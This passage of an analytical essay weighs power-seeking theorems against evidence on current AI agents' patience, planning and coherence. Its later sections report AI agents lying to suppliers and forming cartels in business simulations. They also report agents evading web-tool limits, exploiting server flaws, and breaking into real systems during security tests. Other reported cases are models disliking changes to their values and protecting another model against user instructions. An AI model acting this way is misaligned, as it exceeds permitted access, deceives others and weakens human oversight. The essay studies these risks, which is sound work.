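Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They can accept that agents would choose Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between dream states and value them all alike, much as it values shutdown. He has some sympathy with the second answer, but it means we can't predict behaviour by counting states.

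A defender can reply that we should count only states that differ in ways the agent might care about, however the modeller labels them. The outside world plausibly contains many more of these than a network of sheep-counting routines does. If the agent values all 27 dream states identically, they count as one option, and its chance of entering Dreamland falls back to a quarter. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what agents care about, which the permutation argument was supposed to avoid.

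Some agents would avoid Dreamland for a simpler reason. A robot that wants clean rooms gets nothing from counting sheep, just as it gets nothing from being off. We can predict this from its goal alone.

### Goals an agent could easily have had

Even with the right list of states, an agent acts on its own goal, not on permutations of it. Thorstad suggests that the theorems are most naturally read as claims about luck. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many permuted goals that favour resistance.

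He doubts that an agent could so easily have ended up with such goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who prefers robbery, but he doesn't think he could easily have become that person, even with different parents. Adding blackmail and murder makes four outcomes and 24 permutations, 18 of which rank a crime first. The share that favours crime has risen from a half to three quarters, but he is hardly any more likely to become a criminal.

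The best reply is to permute only what training leaves open, as Krakovna and Kramar do by reassigning rewards among states that never came up in training. One answer, based on Thorstad's argument, is that a person who has never faced a particular temptation can still recognise it as wrong, and a capable AI system might generalise in the same way. His evidence includes GPT-4o's refusal to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But GPT-4o was answering a question, and a system might act differently in the middle of a task.

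Counting permutations may still fairly describe what happens when training fails. Suppose there is a 95% chance that training gives a patient agent a goal that favours accepting shutdown, and that otherwise its goal is effectively random. In the small world, its chance of avoiding shutdown is then 0.05 × 0.75, or just under 4%. The theorems help with the 0.75, but the prediction depends mostly on the 95%, which has to come from evidence about training.

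### How much can we predict from random goals?

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and finds that we can still predict little. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. In his three-act example, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.

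He also finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's current desires. But a bias towards an act need not make that act likely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

A bias towards more choices does not always favour survival either. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six risk of death and face the same choice again if it survives. All else equal, Gallow's agent tends to play, because playing leads to more choices. In a simple version where every outcome has an independent uniform value and survivors pick between two further outcomes, the agent plays 64% of the time. In reply to comments on a draft, Gallow said that there are more power-seeking plans but that they leave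 more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The bias towards keeping one's desires matters for shutdown because people may switch a system off to change its goals. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible of the convergent goals proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), dispute even this one, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

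Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. His agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes, with no discount factor, so patience plays no part in his results. One position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. This result favours survival if the agent could survive, do nothing, and still get whatever would have followed its destruction.

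That differs from Gallow's even odds because the two use different models. Gallow lets the agent care about which act it chose, so surviving and doing nothing is never the same outcome as being destroyed. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, which it may be able to reach by several routes. His model suits a system that cares only about results, while Gallow's suits one that also cares how it gets them. Tarsney allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power, but he suggests that an attraction to power is just as likely if we know nothing about the agent's goals. Developers who train systems to accept correction are trying to make the aversion more likely.

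Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with random goals tend to choose. In his example, an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can either rule out any one and leave the others equally likely, or raise the chance of any one to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. The better option depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

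| Agent's goal | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the other nine 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the other nine 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Knowing more about an agent's goals can make prediction possible again. If each outcome's utility is an independent uniform draw, the agent favours one outcome about 89% of the time. But this figure depends on the uniform distribution, which real goals may not follow. Tarsney adds that exact figures hardly matter to someone worried about catastrophe, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming.

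Tarsney thinks convergence is much more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve almost any goal, but the agent must still weigh the risk of seeking it. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.9 will try only if its chance of success is above 90%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.1 needs only a little over 10%. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for such control and pursuing it is dangerous, he expects convergence to have relatively little predictive value.

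The condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, because what counts as near-absolute power depends on which outcomes the agent cares about. If a coding agent cares only about whether its program passes the tests, permission to edit the test file could give it nearly all the power it has a use for.

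## How farsighted and how consistent are current AI agents?

Current AI agents can pursue an assigned task for many hours, but studies from 2025 and 2026 found little sign that they have goals that extend beyond it. Their judgement on open-ended work is weaker than their persistence, and their failures vary from run to run. When asked about delayed rewards, language models often favour waiting, but their answers are weak evidence of how an agent will act.

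### Questions about delayed rewards

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested language models' patience by offering them a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would value as much as $1,000 now. If a model values $2,000 in two years as much as $1,000 now, it gives rewards two years away half the weight of immediate ones.

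The weights GPT-4o gave to delayed rewards followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved in larger models, and the researchers conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future. But the shape of the curve doesn't determine how patient a model is. A hyperbolic discounter that divides each reward by one plus the delay in months gives a reward a year away a weight of 0.08, while an exponential discounter with a monthly factor of 0.99 gives it 0.89.

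Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent discount curve, and many models may fall into this group. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum (around $25, $55 or $85) later. An agent that discounts in the ordinary way waits more often when the extra money is greater and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, didn't show this pattern.

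Where a discount rate can be estimated, it tends to be low. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 27-question test that psychologists give to people. The test assumes that people divide a reward's value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. People average a k of about 0.013, so a reward loses half its value when it is 77 days away. The models' k was three to eight times lower, so a reward loses half its value when it is about 230 to 615 days away.

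These preferences weren't stable, however. Reasoning in writing before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient. Adding a particular vector to the smaller model's internal activations also made it favour long-term answers, multiplying their odds by about 3.4.

A model may also be imitating human impatience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces one model's explanation of why it preferred a slightly smaller, earlier payment. The model wrote that it had no use for money and had used research on hyperbolic discounting to estimate how a typical person would choose. Models' explanations of their own answers are often unreliable, but this one is plausible because the questions closely resemble textbook experiments.

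Even if these rates did determine how agents act, they would hardly matter within a task. At the human rate, a reward one day away keeps 98.7% of its value. For an agent that takes one action a minute, that is a discount factor γ of about 0.99999 per action. Such discounting would make an agent care less about rewards months away, but it would give the agent little reason to accept shutdown halfway through a day's work.

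None of these studies tested whether an agent would give up something real during a run for a later benefit while the experimenter varied only the delay. Measuring patience in behavior would require such a test.

### Using a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models consider a time limit when choosing, which is closer to a test of planning than of patience. They wrote 960 investment questions offering either $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. In the key questions, the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller sum met the deadline.

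About half the time, the 4-billion-parameter model chose the sum that would come too late, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models compared, only those from the leading companies, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models in that group relied on a simple rule that failed at longer time limits. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The test requires only one inference about dates, so a high score doesn't show that a model can plan through many dependent steps.

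### Settling too early on a known option

Agents can also lose reward by failing to explore. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on tic-tac-toe and on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The models tended to settle on whichever option had given the best reward so far, and to repeat actions that appeared often in their recent history. They also showed a "knowing-doing gap", the paper's term for having the knowledge to choose well but failing to act on it.

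"Greedy" here differs from having a discount factor of zero, because even a patient agent can explore too little if it underrates what it might learn. Impatience might also reduce exploration, since the benefits come later, and the experiments don't fully separate these causes. But impatience doesn't easily explain the knowing-doing gap, since an impatient agent that knew the best option would still take it.

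Schmied and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on their self-generated reasoning. The models explored more, and the gap narrowed. Because an agent that knows of more options has more reason to avoid shutdown, training that improves exploration could make an agent more likely to avoid shutdown without changing its goal. These were small games in which each choice was rewarded quickly, so the results may not carry over to long tasks, where exploring takes more resources.

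### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. A task's length is the estimated time a skilled person needs to complete it, though an agent may finish much faster. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 197 days over the whole period it had measured. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

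METR published a new version with longer tasks on November 20. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

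An agent's time horizon reflects a combination of planning depth, judgement, knowledge and the ability to recover from mistakes, but it doesn't measure patience. An agent with a week-long time horizon doesn't necessarily plan a week ahead, because it can build a large system by fixing one failing test after another, as a programmer can.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for some purposes. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task and is equally likely to fail at any point. It would then have an 80% chance of finishing a 13-hour task and a 99% chance of finishing one that takes about 35 minutes. Real failures probably don't occur at a constant rate, but the calculation illustrates why an agent that can do a week's work might still be unable to carry out a long plan that allows no mistakes.

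### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR's new tests also include tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

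A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, as with code and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as with choosing a research direction. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives more evidence of the same gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six current models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

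This matters for the theorems because valuing an unfamiliar state is more like these tasks than like passing a test. An agent may judge exactly how good its program is but estimate poorly what it could achieve with more money or another year of operation. Its state valuations could then be accurate near the end of a coding task but unreliable for the distant outcomes that shutdown would prevent.

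Some evidence suggests that larger models value intermediate states sensibly in simple cases. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations, each with two starting states and two possible endings. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending with 70% probability and the other with 20%. If the endings are worth 1 and 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' stated preferences came closer to this pattern. The effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, so the models may have relied more on familiar facts about the world than on the probabilities they were given.

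### A simulated year in business

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent manages stock, prices, suppliers and refunds, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, and the best models on the leaderboard have made a small fraction of that.

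In a competitive version, three models ran rival machines for a year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. We can't compare this balance directly with the $63,000 estimate, because rivals push prices down.

The test is useful because early decisions affect income months later. But a low balance can have several causes. An agent might buy too little stock because it neglects later sales, can't work out what it will need, or underestimates demand. As in the search experiment by Lamont and colleagues, we can't identify the cause from the score alone.

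The agents' tactics are more informative about instrumental behaviour. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, planned to make a competitor its dependent customer so that it could control his supplies and prices. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

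Controlling a competitor's supplies is a kind of power, and the plan fits the claim that power helps with many goals. But the agent's instructions gave it a reason to want profit at the end of the year, which more control over prices would help it earn. The plan therefore shows that a current model can recognise the value of lasting control and try to gain it, but not that the model would want that control after the simulation ended.

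### Are the errors noise or a steady wrong goal?

A farsighted optimal policy pursues one goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of AI models look like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal or like noise. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

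Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family were tested on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually lead to longer runs, but even on the same question, long attempts were more incoherent than short ones, although they succeeded about as often.

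Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Allowing more reasoning or combining several answers reduced incoherence. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

That prediction goes beyond the measurements, which measure the consistency of an agent's results, not of its goals. An agent might always try to get into a locked file and succeed half the time, which would count as high variance even though its goal never changed. Another might give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time because it lacks a fact. That error would be pure bias, but it wouldn't come from a wrong goal.

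On any single test, a more reliable model automatically scores as more incoherent on the programming measure, because its few remaining failures are intermittent. Suppose a model's code passes a test in a share p of its runs. The squared bias is (1−p)² and the variance is p(1−p), so the total error is 1−p and the incoherence is p. A model that passes 10% of the time has an incoherence of 0.1, and one that passes 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9. This effect doesn't explain the comparison between long and short attempts, where success rates were similar, but it is a reason not to read high incoherence as a lack of purpose.

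Mazeika and colleagues found the opposite trend with size when they asked 23 models which of two described outcomes they preferred, using a set of 500 outcomes. Preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, were rarer in larger models and occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest. When these models answered open-ended questions, they named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

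The two findings are compatible. A model can rank described outcomes consistently and still be unreliable at reaching the ones it prefers through a long series of actions. If the noise is mostly in the actions, long plans to resist shutdown are less likely to work, but the agent still has a reason to attempt them. If a plan needs 20 separate steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only 36% of the time, unless the agent can notice and correct its mistakes.

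### Power and self-preservation in stated preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for convergent instrumental goals. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' preferences. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power. Larger models were more opposed to coercive power, though some capable models still favoured it.

Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models more strongly disliked reversals of their strongest preferences. The theory of goal preservation predicts this kind of preference, but they note that it doesn't mean current models actively resist changes to their values. A model could also dislike such futures because it considers its present values right, without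 having worked out that keeping them would be useful.

### Working around restrictions

Observations of agents at work give better evidence of how they behave. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four categories of actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

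In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. On one form, a police tip line, Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to have information about a homicide. The news agency IANS reports in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that the model left the name and contact fields empty. It is difficult to see what long-term advantage the model could have gained from this tip.

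More serious incidents happened during security tests in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The table covers the three cases that Anthropic examined in depth.

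| Model | What it did | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | It continued when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to outsiders | It stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued |
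| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's | It already knew the company was real, but attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation |

These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. But the searches covered many kinds of work, most of which gave the models no reason to attack anything, so the rate in comparable situations could be much higher. In the UK AI Security Institute's own security test of Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately enabled, the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

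Newer models did better in a simulated version of the problem. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This level of inconsistency isn't very reassuring for a system that runs many times. If each run has an independent 30% chance of a harmful action, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten runs will include one.

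### Does wanting to finish the task explain these cases?

Anthropic's September assessment found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. They kept trying to solve the exercises, did not try to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent trying to secure its own long-term operation would have had little reason to abort.

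An agent that cares only about its present task can still have a strong reason to get around a restriction. The trade-off is the same as for resisting shutdown. If finishing the task is worth 1 and a workaround has a 20% chance of success, trying the workaround has an expected value of 0.2. An agent that values an honest report of failure at 0.3, and can't make one after trying the workaround, will therefore stop, while one that places no value on such a report may well try. This example doesn't depend on the discount factor or on anything that happens after the task.

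The agent does have to care about rewards many steps ahead, which fits the undiscounted objectives that most published methods use to train language-model agents. However, training may have directly reinforced habits such as trying another method after a failure, so persistence doesn't prove that an agent cares about distant rewards.

Wanting to finish also can't fully explain the break-in, since many people want to finish their work and don't break into a company to do it. Anthropic calls the missing restraint recklessness. It also found that a model's reasoning was biased, interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the model to continue. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

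This kind of misjudgement matters more than random error would because it is biased in a particular direction. An agent whose judgement favours whatever lets it continue could resist interruption more than an optimal agent with the same goal would. Better reasoning might not correct the bias, because the agent can also use that reasoning to find better excuses.

Some behaviour doesn't fit the explanation. In a separate set of case studies, Anthropic describes models that acted on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Protecting another model doesn't help finish an unrelated task, so these systems appear to have some concerns that didn't come from their instructions. Such concerns needn't extend far into the future, since the threatened model is part of the present situation.

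The incidents also don't rule out longer-term goals, which could have led to the same steps. To test for such goals, researchers would have to offer an agent something useful only after its task ends, such as continued operation or more computing power, and see whether it would give up any success on the task to get it.

The distinction will matter less if tasks keep getting longer. An agent that cares only about a one-hour coding task has no reason to mind being shut down that evening, but one that runs a business for a year has a reason to stay in operation and secure its supplies until the year ends, even if it doesn't care what happens afterwards. An agent given a standing job with no end date could have much the same incentives as one with a discount factor close to 1, even if it cares only about that job.
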